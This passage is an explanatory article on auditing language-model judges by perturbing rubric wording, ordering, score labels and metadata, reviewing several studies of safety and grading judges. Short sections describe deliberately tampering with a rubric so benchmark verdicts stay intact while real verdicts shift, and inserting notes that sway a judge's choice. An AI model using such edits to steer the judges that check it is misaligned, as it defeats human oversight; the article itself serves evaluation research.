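# Testing whether a rubric's wording biases a language-model judge: perturbation audits and their limits

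## What a rubric audit changes and what it measures

A language-model judge is a language model that grades a piece of material using a rubric and returns a verdict from a fixed set, such as A or B, safe or unsafe, or a score from 1 to 5. The rubric is the written grading instructions, which consist of the criteria, their exceptions and descriptions of what each score means. A perturbation audit measures how much the verdicts depend on how the rubric is written. The auditor changes the rubric in a controlled way, keeps the material and the judge fixed, and counts the verdicts that change.

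Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests Claude for political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite political perspectives (Anthropic, 2026). Another Claude model judges whether the two answers match in depth and quality, whether they acknowledge other views, and whether Claude refused.

The word "rubric" comes from education, where it means a marking scheme. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric yields one overall verdict, an analytic rubric gives a separate score for each dimension of quality, and an atomic rubric gives a yes or no on each of many small propositions. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, has 48,562 yes-or-no criteria, all written by physicians. A safety policy is also a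 rubric when a judge applies it. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), each judge receives a written policy and a record of what an AI agent did, and returns "safe" or "unsafe".

### From verdict to training signal

Developers also train models on verdicts. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's verdicts, a method now known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. An assistant model writes two responses to a prompt. The judge receives the conversation, the responses marked A and B, and one principle drawn at random from a set of 16. One of the principles calls for the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities for A and B become the preference label.

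Bai and colleagues made 182,831 labels in this way, added 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, and trained a preference model on the mixture. The preference model gives each response a single score, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. The preference model does not receive the principles as input, so at this stage their wording can affect the assistant only through the labels.

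Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared this kind of training with training on human labels. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from a baseline trained with neither 71% of the time, against 73% for the model trained on human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. They also tested a method without a preference model, in which the judge rates each response from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one and rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

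Other developers split the verdict into parts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a set-up in which the judge checks a response against one criterion at a time, and a weighted sum of the results becomes the reward. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 such criteria and trained three models on a reward built from 89 of them. Anthropic reports that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including "rankings of possible responses".

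There is less evidence on how much a change in wording affects the trained model. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage over-reactive and accusatory responses and thought the trained model behaved better, but they did not measure the effect. Gaebler and colleagues measured how changing the rewards affects the trained model. When they raised the reward for conservative argument and lowered it for liberal argument, the trained models moved to the right, including on political topics kept out of the training data. However, they changed only the weights of the criteria and kept the wording the same. A rubric audit measures how a change in wording affects the judge's verdicts.

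### One change to the rubric and nothing else

The basic step of an audit is a counterfactual perturbation, which makes one change to the rubric while keeping the item and the judge the same. Comparing different rubrics on different items can't isolate the effect of wording, as an experiment in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* shows. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the text of medical grading criteria, without the answers, and it predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance. That could mean that a criterion's wording sways the judge, but it could equally mean that some criteria are harder to satisfy and the classifier learned which ones. Holding the item fixed removes the second explanation.

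*MAWILE*, an audit tool for developers (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), separates four things an auditor can vary: the rubric, the rest of the judge's prompt, the input to the system under evaluation, and that system's output. The judge model, its settings and the program that extracts the verdict stay the same.

Many reliability tests vary the output being graded. For example, the Judge Reliability Harness, software that the research institute RAND released in February 2026, keeps the rubric the same and makes altered copies of an answer (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, *Judge Reliability Harness*, 2026). One copy breaks the rubric on purpose, so the verdict should change. Others keep the content but change the line spacing, phrasing or length, so the verdict should stay the same. A further test submits identical copies to check whether the judge gives the same verdict each time.

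Dev and colleagues ran four judges on four benchmarks and found none reliable on all of them. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse that threatens public safety, the judges gave the expected verdict on only half of the answers rewritten to break the rubric. The samples were very small (ten items for three benchmarks and sixteen for the fourth), so the individual percentages are rough.

Suppose a rubric for questions about medicines contains this rule: "Prefer the response that gives no dose, unless the user says that a doctor prescribed the drug." A test like the RAND harness's would paraphrase the response but not the rule. A rubric audit would instead keep the response unchanged and put the rule's exception first: "Unless the user says that a doctor prescribed the drug, prefer the response that gives no dose." A judge that passes one of these tests could still fail the other.

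### What an auditor can change

A rewrite is a changed version of the rubric. It is an equivalent rewrite if people have checked that it calls for the same judgement as the original. Most rubrics can be changed in at least six places.

| Element | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Wording | "must not" becomes "is prohibited from" |
| Order of criteria | accuracy moves from the top of the list to the bottom |
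| Place of exceptions | an exception moves out of its rule into a section of its own |
| Score labels | the scale 1 to 5 becomes A to E |
| Scale descriptions | the text for a score of 3 changes from "adequate" to "partly correct" |
| Examples | a sample answer with its score joins the prompt |

Some of these changes are more likely than others to alter what a rubric means. Reordering a list of criteria normally doesn't change its meaning. A new scale description or example usually adds information, so a resulting change in the judge's verdict may be appropriate. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, one group of researchers found that representative examples increased judges' agreement with human graders, while too much complexity in a rubric reduced it. Small changes of wording can also alter a rule. Weng and colleagues treat "is prohibited from" as equivalent to "must not", but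 they count "should avoid" as a weaker rule that should change some verdicts.

Researchers already knew that judges react to such details. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) cites three papers from 2024: Sclar and colleagues on small rewordings that kept a prompt's meaning, Guo and Vosoughi on the order of the options, and Stureborg and colleagues on changes to the scoring rubric. In 2023, Lee and colleagues found that the order of two responses could affect the judge's verdict, especially if the judge was a small model, and averaged the verdicts from both orders to compensate.

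The effects in that literature are accidental. An author picks one of several reasonable wordings, with no particular verdict in mind, and the verdicts differ from those another wording would have produced. In tampering, the person who edits the rubric wants to change the verdicts and can try many wordings before choosing one. An audit of ordinary rewrites estimates the effect of a typical wording, which may be a poor guide to the effect of the worst wording someone could find. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) describes tampering that leaves verdicts on a benchmark intact but shifts them on the material the judge is actually used to assess. Accident and tampering are not perfectly distinct, since a program that automatically revises a rubric to raise a benchmark score might produce such an edit without anyone intending it.

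### A worked example

An audit might use 100 pairs of responses to questions about medicines, each with a response A that gives a dose and a response B that does not. The judge grades all the pairs under the original rubric, then again under a rewrite that puts the exception first.

| | A under the rewrite | B under the rewrite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A under the original | 49 | 6 | 55 |
| B under the original | 2 | 43 | 45 |
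| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

A flip is a different verdict on the same item under two prompts. Six of the 100 verdicts flipped from A to B and two from B to A, so the flip rate is (6 + 2) / 100, or 8%. The net shift is the flips in one direction minus the flips in the other, as a share of all items. Here it is (6 − 2) / 100, or 4 points towards B, which matches the drop in A's wins from 55 pairs to 51.

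Some of those flips might have happened anyway, because language models do not always return the same output for the same input. To measure this, the auditor runs the original prompt a second time and finds that 3 of the 100 verdicts differ. This 3% rate is called jitter. Subtracting it from the 8% flip rate gives an excess flip rate of 5%, but does not identify which of the eight flips came from the rewrite.

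Weng and colleagues use the same definition. They run the same prompt three times at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible, and calculate the share of the three pairs of runs that disagree.

The same flip rate can accompany different net shifts. If four verdicts had gone each way, the flip rate would still be 8% but the net shift would be zero. If all eight had gone from A to B, the net shift would be 8 points. The flip rate measures how many individual verdicts depend on the wording, which matters to anyone who relies on a particular verdict, such as a safety team deciding whether to release an agent. The net shift measures whether the wording favours one kind of response. This matters more for training, because flips in one direction can teach the next model a preference, while flips that cancel out make the labels noisier. On a set as large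 as the 182,831 comparisons of Bai and colleagues, a net shift of 4 points would mean that the responses without a dose won about 7,300 more pairs.

Jitter raises the flip rate but tends to cancel out in the net shift. Two runs of an identical prompt are interchangeable, so over many items their disagreements fall about equally often in each direction. On 100 pairs, they may not cancel exactly.

The net shift is interpretable here only because A always stands for the response with a dose. If A were whichever response came first on the page, a shift towards B would indicate a preference for position and nothing about doses. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, avoid this problem by tracing each verdict back to the original response whenever they swap the display order. Opposite shifts can also cancel to a net shift of zero, for example if the judge moves towards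 caution on questions about children and away from it on questions about adults, so an auditor has reason to compute the net shift separately for each kind of item.

Counting flips can also miss smaller changes in the judge's output. On a scale of 1 to 10, the auditor must decide how large a difference counts as a change. In one demonstration of their tool, Hassell and colleagues counted a one-point difference as no change. When the training label is a probability, as in the method of Bai and colleagues, a rewrite could lower the judge's probability for A from 90% to 60%. This would change the training signal a good deal but leave the flip rate at zero.

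### Why a stable judge may still be wrong

A judge can easily have a low excess flip rate for the wrong reason. Weng and colleagues point out that a judge that ignored the policy would pass a test of equivalent rewrites, because no change to the policy could affect its verdicts. They therefore pair that test with another, in which the policy becomes stricter or more lenient and the verdicts should change to match.

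Bagaria and colleagues tried an extreme version on a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They kept the medical conversation and the answer fixed and reversed the criterion, which should have reversed the judge's verdict. The verdict reversed for 16.8% of the answers from one model and 32.2% of those from another. Expecting a reversal every time is probably too strict, since an answer that gives no dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives a wrong dose", and a small model wrote the reversed criteria. Even so, rates this low suggest that the judge's verdicts were stable in large part because they depended little on the criterion.

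Hassell and colleagues found a milder case among three judges that scored conversations from 1 to 10. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest, changed its scores least often under edits that preserved meaning. It was also the least accurate of the three, at about 50%, and the least reliable at detecting when an answer had been made worse.

A judge can also apply a bad rubric faithfully, and no rewrite that preserves the rubric's meaning would expose that. Agreement among several judges doesn't show that a verdict is right either. Ba and colleagues warn that models with similar training data and habits may agree for the same wrong reason. To find out whether a verdict is right, an auditor needs evidence besides stability, usually human labels, and those may not carry over to new material. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites work in which judges of harmfulness did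 little better than chance when the material came from people trying to provoke harmful answers.

Auditors differ over what to compare. Some believe equivalent rewrites of a rubric should produce equal verdicts, and count every excess flip as a fault. Others compare the current rubric with a frozen reference rubric, an earlier version that they run on the same items. A third group looks for agreement across many prompts and judges, and suspects any wording whose verdicts differ from the rest. They also disagree about how much of the change in verdicts is noise, how many items and rewrites an audit needs, and whether any audit can catch a rubric that someone has altered on purpose.

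## The view that equivalent rubrics must give equal verdicts

Weng and colleagues make the strictest case for comparing a rubric with its own rewrites. They argue that a safety verdict should depend only on what the agent did and what the policy requires. If two companies adopt the same rule but word it differently, an agent that passes under one text should not fail under the other. They call this property policy invariance and treat it as a minimum requirement for using a judge's verdicts as ground truth.

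This goes further than the familiar complaint that language models are sensitive to prompts. Rephrasing a question about the boiling point of water doesn't change the right answer, but rewording a rubric can change which verdict is right. If "must not" becomes "should avoid", some agents that broke the policy no longer do. A good judge's verdicts must therefore sometimes change with the wording. Weng and colleagues ask that verdicts stay the same when a rewrite keeps the policy's meaning, and that they move in the expected direction when the standard becomes stricter or more lenient. Any remaining instability should fall mostly on cases where informed people disagree.

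### How the test works

The material consists of 500 records of agents at work, 300 from a public benchmark called ASSEBench and 200 from another called R-Judge. The base policy lists six kinds of unsafe conduct, including helping with illegal activity, sharing user data beyond what the user authorized, and taking a consequential action that the user did not verify. For each record, a model that is not among the judges writes five new versions of the policy. A sixth version adds irrelevant metadata. Applied to the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization", the changes look like this:

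| Change | Same meaning? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | Yes | "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorization has been verified." |
| Vocabulary | Yes | "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent." |
| Place of the exception | Yes | "When proper authorization has been verified, sharing of private information is acceptable", then a sentence calling any other sharing a violation |
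| Strength of the rule | No | "The agent should avoid sharing private information without reasonable indication of authorization." |
| Framing | No | "The agent handles private information appropriately when it verifies authorization before sharing", then a sentence calling sharing without verification unsafe |
| Metadata | Should change nothing | The original clause with a version number and review date attached |

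Three annotators then compare rewrites with the original on six dimensions of meaning:

- the force of the rule (must, should or may)
- the behaviour it covers
- its exceptions
- who carries the burden of proof
- the default verdict when the facts are uncertain
- how serious a risk has to be before it counts as unsafe

A rewrite counts as equivalent only if all three annotators find that it preserves all six dimensions. Of the rewrites meant to be equivalent, 97% passed at the first attempt, and the generator replaced the rest until they passed. Of the rewrites meant to alter strength or framing, the annotators found at least one changed dimension in 70% and none in the other 30%.

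Requiring unanimity on six dimensions is demanding, but the examples are still open to argument. "Consent" and "authorization" are not always synonyms, since a patient can consent to a disclosure that the hospital has not authorized. The rewrite that moves the exception also closely resembles the one that changes the framing, since both open with acceptable conduct and end with the violation. Weng and colleagues count the first as equivalent because the order of clauses implies no priority and the default verdict stays the same. They count the second as a change because it may tilt borderline cases towards "safe". Others could reasonably classify these rewrites differently, and the classification matters because moving exceptions produced some of the largest effects in the study.

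The certification also lacks a human control. The annotators compared the two wordings side by side but did not grade agents under each one. Careful people might sometimes flip their verdicts too, in which case an excess of zero would be too strict a target for a judge.

Each judge receives each of the five main rewrites once, in addition to the three runs of the original policy that measure jitter. In symbols, the excess flip rate for a rewrite T is

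excess(T) = P_flip(T) − P_jitter

where P_flip(T) is the flip rate under that rewrite and P_jitter is the judge's jitter. The verdict that stands for the original is the majority of its three runs. A majority is steadier than a single run, so the subtraction probably removes slightly too much. Weng and colleagues decided in advance that an excess above 5% would matter in practice.

A separate run on 200 ASSEBench records replaces a strict policy with a lenient one that covers the same six kinds of conduct. The strict policy uses phrases such as "no exceptions" and defaults to "unsafe" in cases of doubt, while the lenient policy uses phrases such as "clearly and significantly" and leans towards "safe" in borderline cases.

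The last step is to sort the flips by whether they fall on clear or ambiguous records. Each ASSEBench record has two human labels, one given under a strict protocol and one under a lenient protocol. A record is clear if the two labels agree and ambiguous if they don't. Only about a tenth of the benchmark is ambiguous, so Weng and colleagues oversampled ambiguous records to make up half of the 300 records.

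### What happened to the verdicts

The four main judges are small, inexpensive models of the kind developers use for automated safety checks. Weng and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-sol, a flagship OpenAI model.

| Judge | Jitter | Excess flips, equivalent rewrites pooled | Excess flips, exception moved | Flips, strict to lenient | Share of flips on clear records under equivalent rewrites | Policy Invariance Score |
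|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% | 18% | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% | 31% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% | 43% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% | 29% | 0.03 to 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 31% | 0.54 |

A negative excess means that the rewrites changed fewer verdicts than rerunning the original prompt did. The pooled excess is statistically distinguishable from zero for Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini, but only Gemini's exceeds the researchers' practical threshold of 5%. Some kinds of rewrite had larger effects. Moving exceptions to the front flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond jitter, and changing sentence structure flipped 10.4% of Gemini's. GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini all had raw flip rates of 8% to 9% under equivalent rewrites, so they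 would have looked about equally unstable without the correction for jitter, but most of GPT-5.4-mini's flips were jitter.

Gemini often returned output too malformed to extract a verdict from, and its 7.6% flip rate excludes those cases. Counting every unreadable reply to an equivalent rewrite as a flip raises the rate to 26.6%. The true rate lies between the two, so the table gives Gemini's score as a range.

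In one flip, DeepSeek judged an agent that had republished copyrighted public-health material. It returned "safe" in all three runs with the original policy and again when the policy was rewritten in the passive voice. When "is prohibited from" replaced "must not", it returned "unsafe" and cited the copyright notice in its explanation. The same substitution changed Claude Haiku's verdict from "unsafe" to "safe" for an agent that scraped a competitor's prices. Weng and colleagues suspect that the judges have memorized policy templates in which certain verbs go with certain verdicts, but two cases that changed in opposite directions can't establish that.

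In a third case, the agent had correctly refused an illegal request, but the judge returned "unsafe" in every run with the original policy. Moving an exception unrelated to the case changed the verdict to "safe". This change counts against the judge in the audit, even though the second verdict seems correct.

Weng and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, several times more than any equivalent rewrite. The figures support the conclusion better for smaller changes of meaning. DeepSeek's excess was 9.1% when an exception moved but −2.5% when "must not" became "should avoid", so moving a clause affected that judge more than weakening the rule did.

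Of the 516 verdicts that flipped between the strict and lenient policies across the five judges, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe". This is good evidence that the policy text affects the verdicts, but weaker evidence that they moved by the right amount. Each of the four main judges flipped its verdict on between 30% and 68% of the clear records, where the strict and lenient human labels agree. The comparison is loose because the human labellers did not work from these two policies, but it raises the possibility that the judges overreact to a change of standard. Weng and colleagues say that the shift should be proportional, but their score measures only its direction.

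Adding metadata (a version number and review notes) flipped 2.5% of Gemini's verdicts and 10.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's, though it should have had no effect. Those are raw rates, and jitter would account for much of GPT-5.4-mini's. The direction of the flips is harder to attribute to noise, since across the four main judges 35 verdicts changed from "safe" to "unsafe" and only 8 changed the other way. An official-looking header seems to make judges apply a policy slightly more strictly.

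These results depend on the policy as well as the judge. Weng and colleagues wrote a second base policy around ASSEBench's own risk categories, had annotators certify 750 new rewrites, and tested the four main judges on 150 records. GPT-5.4-mini, which had the smallest pooled excess under the first policy, now had the largest, at 6.1%. Claude Haiku's fell from 3.6% to 0.5%, the smallest of the four. DeepSeek's Policy Invariance Score rose from 0.28, near the bottom, to 0.66, the highest single score. A developer who picks a judge based on a published invariance test may therefore pick the wrong one for a different policy.

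Some of that movement may have come from updates to the models. When the researchers later repeated the original test with the same policy, Gemini's pooled excess had dropped from 7.6% to 3.2%. They suggest provider updates as a possible cause, and recommend that auditors record the model version and date.

### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine the three requirements into one number between 0 and 1:

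score = max(0, 1 − 5 × [0.4 × E + 0.3 × (1 − D) + 0.3 × U])

E is the pooled excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites, with negative values set to zero. D is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go in the expected direction. U is the share of all flips under the five main rewrites that are unreasonable. The researchers call a flip unreasonable if it occurs on a clear record under an equivalent rewrite.

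For DeepSeek, E is 0.035, D is 1 and U is 0.43. The bracket is 0.014 + 0 + 0.129 = 0.143. Multiplying this by 5 and subtracting the result from 1 gives about 0.28.

Weng and colleagues say that their weights reflect a prior view of how serious each failure is and are not calibrated against real consequences. They chose the factor of 5 so that the worst result would land near zero. When they reran the ranking with 2,000 random sets of weights, GPT-5.4-mini came first in nearly every one. The order at the bottom depended on how they treated Gemini's unreadable replies.

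A more serious problem is that U accounts for most of the differences between judges. D was at or near 1 for all of them, so the score reduces to roughly 1 − 2E − 1.5U. For DeepSeek, nine-tenths of the deduction comes from U. Unlike E, U has no correction for jitter. GPT-5.6-sol flipped less often under equivalent rewrites than under reruns, so its flips could all be noise, yet it is labelled "fragile" because 31% of its flips count as unreasonable.

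U also depends on the mix of clear and ambiguous records. Claude Haiku and DeepSeek each judged 100 clear and 50 ambiguous ASSEBench records, and three of the five rewrites were equivalent. If their flips had been spread at random across records and rewrites, U would have been about 2/3 × 3/5, or 40%. DeepSeek's U was close to that at 43%, and Claude Haiku's was lower at 31%. GPT-5.4-mini judged equal numbers of clear and ambiguous records, so random flips would have given 30%. This difference in mix alone changes the score by 0.15.

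The excess flip rate on the clear records alone is a better guide to those records, because it does subtract jitter. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini, all distinguishable from zero. The rates on ambiguous records were similar. So wording does change some verdicts that ought to be easy for the four smaller judges. The effect is a few percent of verdicts, whereas the 18% to 43% is a share of flips.

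Moving an exception might also change the meaning by giving one obligation more emphasis. Weng and colleagues repeated the split without the rewrites that did this, and unreasonable flips still made up 15% to 34% of the remainder.

### Why the test must run in both directions

A judge that ignores the policy passes any test of equivalent rewrites, so only a change that ought to alter the verdict, such as a new threshold, can expose it. Paraphrases are still needed to catch a judge that reacts to every edit, since that judge would do well on threshold changes.

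The Policy Invariance Score captures this only weakly. A judge that flipped just one of 200 verdicts in the right direction when the policy became lenient would get the maximum score for D. Only the separate flip rate measures how many verdicts changed.

Bagaria and colleagues ran a harsher version of the second half by reversing the criteria. Their test covered 1,000 medical conversations. Mistral-7B wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers inspected them by hand. The reversal rates were low, at 16.8% for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for those written by LLaMA, which at face value suggests that the criterion hardly mattered.

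The breakdown of outcomes suggests a milder reading, because the judge very often rejected both a criterion and its reversal but almost never accepted both. It rejected both for 82.4% of Gemma's answers and accepted both for 0.8%. It accepted at least one version for 176 of Gemma's answers, and in 168 of those cases it rejected the other. LLaMA's answers show the same pattern, with the other version rejected in 322 of 353 cases.

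The judge may have had a strong tendency to find fault, or Mistral-7B may have written reversals that were not true opposites, so that a poor answer could fail both versions. Bagaria and colleagues' hand check makes gross errors less likely, but a reversal can look right and still let an answer fail both. A cleaner test would use criteria with strict negations, such as "mentions a dose" and "does not mention a dose".

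A companion experiment is harder to explain this way. Mistral-7B wrote two answers for each of 493 criteria, one to satisfy it and one to violate it, and the judge should have told them apart. The judge gave the expected pair of verdicts 37.7% of the time, exactly the wrong pair 17.8% of the time, and the same verdict to both answers the rest of the time. Bagaria and colleagues ran their models at temperature 1, a setting that produces varied output, and did not subtract jitter, so some of this result is noise. The experiment also tested only one small judge. GPT-5.6-sol's 59% response to a change of standard suggests that a large model would do better, although nobody has run the reversal test on it.

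The same researchers' classifier, which predicts verdicts from the criteria alone, bears less directly on the equal-verdicts view. Trained on about 43,000 medical criteria, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two verdicts, so guessing gives 0.50.) Criteria that the judge marked as failed tended to be longer and to contain words such as "not" and "fail". But harder criteria may need more words and more negatives. To find out whether the negatives matter, an auditor would have to rewrite the same criteria in positive terms, have people certify that the rewrites are equivalent, and check whether the verdicts flip.

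### Notes that favour one candidate

The metadata in Weng and colleagues' test applied to the whole policy, but a judge's prompt can also include remarks about the individual answers being compared. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, attached such remarks to pairs of computer programs, program repairs and software tests. Execution checks had already established which candidate was correct, and only the remarks varied. One version described candidate A as communicating "in a confident, constructive tone" and candidate B as hesitant. Others described A as a refined revision of B, or as longer and more detailed.

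Each pair ran twice with the two small Qwen judges, once with the correct program as A and once with it as B. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model specialized in code, the results on program generation included these:

| Note about candidate A | Accuracy when A is correct | Accuracy when B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| Refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% |
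| Long and detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% |

The two columns together show that the note praising a program's tone made the judge choose A nearly every time. Someone who had run only the first column might have concluded that the note made the judge more accurate. Averaged over the two positions, accuracy changed little, from 52.7% without a note to 50.5% with the note about tone. The judge was close to guessing even without a note, which helps explain why a single sentence could determine its verdict.

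Results were less extreme for stronger judges. The same note moved the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, from 67.5% to 76.4% when A was correct and from 75.4% to 66.9% when B was. A GPT model's accuracy at judging software tests fell from 77.5% to 61.0% when a note credited A with "rich formatting and engaging trivia". To save money, Zhao and colleagues ran the GPT model only with the correct answer as A, so we can't tell better judgement from a preference for A in its results.

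They also ran identical prompts twice. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict both times on 58.6% of program-generation cases without a note, and on 86.1% with the note about tone. Jitter, the share of verdicts that change between identical runs, thus fell from 41% to 14% while the judge became almost useless. So low jitter doesn't show that a prompt is neutral, and the original prompt's jitter may be a poor estimate of a rewrite's.

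These notes aren't equivalent rewrites of a rubric. A claim that someone has revised a program for correctness is a kind of testimony, and a person might reasonably give it a little weight, but it should not outweigh the code. The data also have a gap, as with Gemini's malformed replies, because Qwen3-4B returned a usable verdict in only 44% of cases and the accuracy figures leave out the rest.

### Order and score labels

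People can always argue about whether two sentences mean the same thing. They have much less to argue about when only the order of a list or the symbols for the scores change, so the equal-verdicts view is strongest for these changes.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that a rubric with five described scores resembles a multiple-choice question. They showed six judges the same five descriptions in ten different orders, so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no preference for position would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even. Since the prompts were the same,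 the direction of the bias must come from the model.

When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also shifted the scores. The practical effect can be large even where average scores look similar. Xu and colleagues found that order alone changed the top-ranked response on 15% to 41% of prompts, which matters to a developer who trains a model on the best of several responses.

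While testing a financial-advice assistant, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) added one example of an answer worth 4 points, and the scores of unrelated answers shifted. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, they tested five judges on four benchmarks, reordering the score descriptions and replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with letter grades or Roman numerals. GPT-4o changed between 16% and 28% of its scores, depending on the change and the benchmark. Qwen3-8B changed up to 46% of its scores when the descriptions ran from 5 down to 1, and the larger Qwen3-32B changed 52% on one benchmark when the labels became Roman numerals.

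These rates are much higher than those of Weng and colleagues, but the two sets aren't directly comparable. A judge's score can change in more ways on a five-point scale than with two verdicts, and most of the changes were small. When GPT-4o changed a score under the descending order, the change averaged about 1.2 points. Li and colleagues also did not subtract jitter.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) made that correction in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*. They reversed the scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and left the criteria unchanged. A score s on the reversed scale then converts to 6 − s on the original. They compared the converted scores with the original ones, ran the original rubric a second time, and calculated how much more the scores changed under the reversal than on the rerun, which is the excess flip rate under another name.

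The researchers tested seven judges on five benchmarks, for a total of 35 combinations. The excess was above zero in 34 of them and above their tolerance of 2 percentage points in 30. It reached 25 percentage points on the four benchmarks with a five-point scale and 33 on the one with a ten-point scale.

The correction changed the ranking of judges as well as the size of the effect. Without it, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 look equally reliable on news summaries, where they kept 80.8% and 81.9% of their scores when the scale was reversed. But on a plain rerun, Gemma repeated 97.7% of its scores and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. Reversal therefore lowered the share of unchanged scores by about 17 points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4.

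A rubric author could make 1 the top score, as German schools do, without meaning to change any verdict. But a reversed scale goes against a strong convention, and people might make mistakes with it too. The measured effect is therefore probably closer to an upper bound for label changes than to a typical value, which limits what can be concluded about everyday rewording.

One remedy is to average scores over more than one version of the rubric. Kim and colleagues average over the two directions, and Xu and colleagues average over random orders of the descriptions. Xu and colleagues found that, for the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did. Agreement with human graders rose mainly for judges with a strong position bias. For the others, averaging removed the bias but left accuracy about the same.

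Li and colleagues' comparison with human graders shows why stability and accuracy can differ in this way. On one benchmark, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores was 0.567 when the descriptions ran from 1 to 5, 0.584 when they ran from 5 to 1, and 0.595 when they came in random order. Roman numerals usually helped GPT-4o and usually hurt DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges. If two equivalent rubrics give one answer different scores, at least one of the scores must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the principle alone. There is also no particular reason to think that the wording a developer already uses is the better one.

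## The view that a rubric should be compared with a frozen reference

A rubric can pass every test that uses equivalent rewrites even if it has changed since its developer last checked it. Suppose someone adds a rule that answers about medicines must recommend seeing a doctor. Every equivalent rewrite of the new rubric contains that rule, so the verdicts may agree with one another and still differ from last month's. To detect such a change, an auditor has to compare the current rubric with a stored earlier version, called the frozen reference rubric.

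Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, show that revising a rubric can make it much stricter without anyone intending it. They graded security reports on invented cloud-computing systems, where they had planted the weaknesses themselves and so knew which reports were correct. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered a list of yes-or-no checks, and a report had to pass all of them. After Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed a hand-written list four times for ambiguities and gaps, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%, and to 11% in a repeat. Most of the added checks were for things the task never required, such as advice on fixing each weakness.

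A test of equivalent rewrites would probably have missed this. Asgari and colleagues presented another overly strict list, which Opus had written from scratch, as a checklist, as a paragraph and as a set of 1-to-5 scores. The judge passed 4%, 4% and 8% of the correct reports, so it applied the wrong standard consistently. Tests that the model wrote for itself also missed the problem. The judge's verdicts matched the model's predicted verdicts on at least 71 of 72 sample reports in every round, because the model had written the samples to the same mistaken standard. A single revision based on 36 labelled reports raised the pass rate for correct reports from 6% to just over 80%.

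### What an auditor can freeze

An auditor can freeze the rubric, the graded items with their human labels, or the judge's weights (the numbers that make up the model), depending on what the audit is meant to test.

| Frozen | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | How far the current rubric's verdicts differ from the old one's under the same judge | Which version is better |
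| Items and human labels | Whether scores on known material have moved towards or away from human judgement | Whether the rubric or the model caused the movement |
| Judge's weights | That a changed model is not the cause | Whether the result holds for the next model |

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) freezes both the judge and a human-written rubric. For the items, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends storing a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the contents. If the set needs correcting, it gets a new identifier and the old comparisons no longer count. The same precaution would suit a rubric.

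Unless a frozen rubric is kept as a reference, scores from before and after a revision are no longer fully comparable. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating models in high-stakes fields, revises its rubric after each round and treats scores as comparable only on the dimensions that stayed the same. Running the old rubric alongside the new one restores the comparison but requires grading everything twice.

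### Separating the rubric from the judge

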